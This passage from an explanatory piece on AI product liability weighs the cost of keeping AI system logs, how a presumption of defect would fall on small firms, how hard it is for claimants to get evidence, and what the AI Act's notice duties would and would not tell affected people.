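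The objection is weaker for the logs. If each application takes up 50 kilobytes, a bank with 100,000 applications a year needs five gigabytes of storage a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Finding the right entry later can be harder. The IAPP article reports that most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping data, but often cannot show that these policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

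A presumption of defect could hurt a small company more than the paperwork would. A large manufacturer can pay experts to disprove the presumption and can survive losing a few cases, but one judgment could bankrupt a start-up. Insurance would help, and insurers might insist on good logs. But a small company's pump can injure someone just as badly, so a complete exemption for small companies would be hard to justify.

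### Objections from claimants

Claimants complain instead that they need evidence to get evidence. The man with the insulin pump has hospital records and a half-empty pump, but someone whose symptoms appeared gradually might have nothing to make the claim plausible. Courts could reduce this problem by asking for fairly little evidence at this stage, since the order only requires the manufacturer to disclose what it has. But if they ask for too little, companies will have to answer speculative demands from competitors and people hoping for a settlement.

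Many people will also not know that they have a claim. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, but not that the system may be wrong about people like them. The Dublin decorator could receive a notice that the bank uses AI and an accurate explanation that a higher income would have led to approval, and still not learn that the model had a problem with self-employed applicants.
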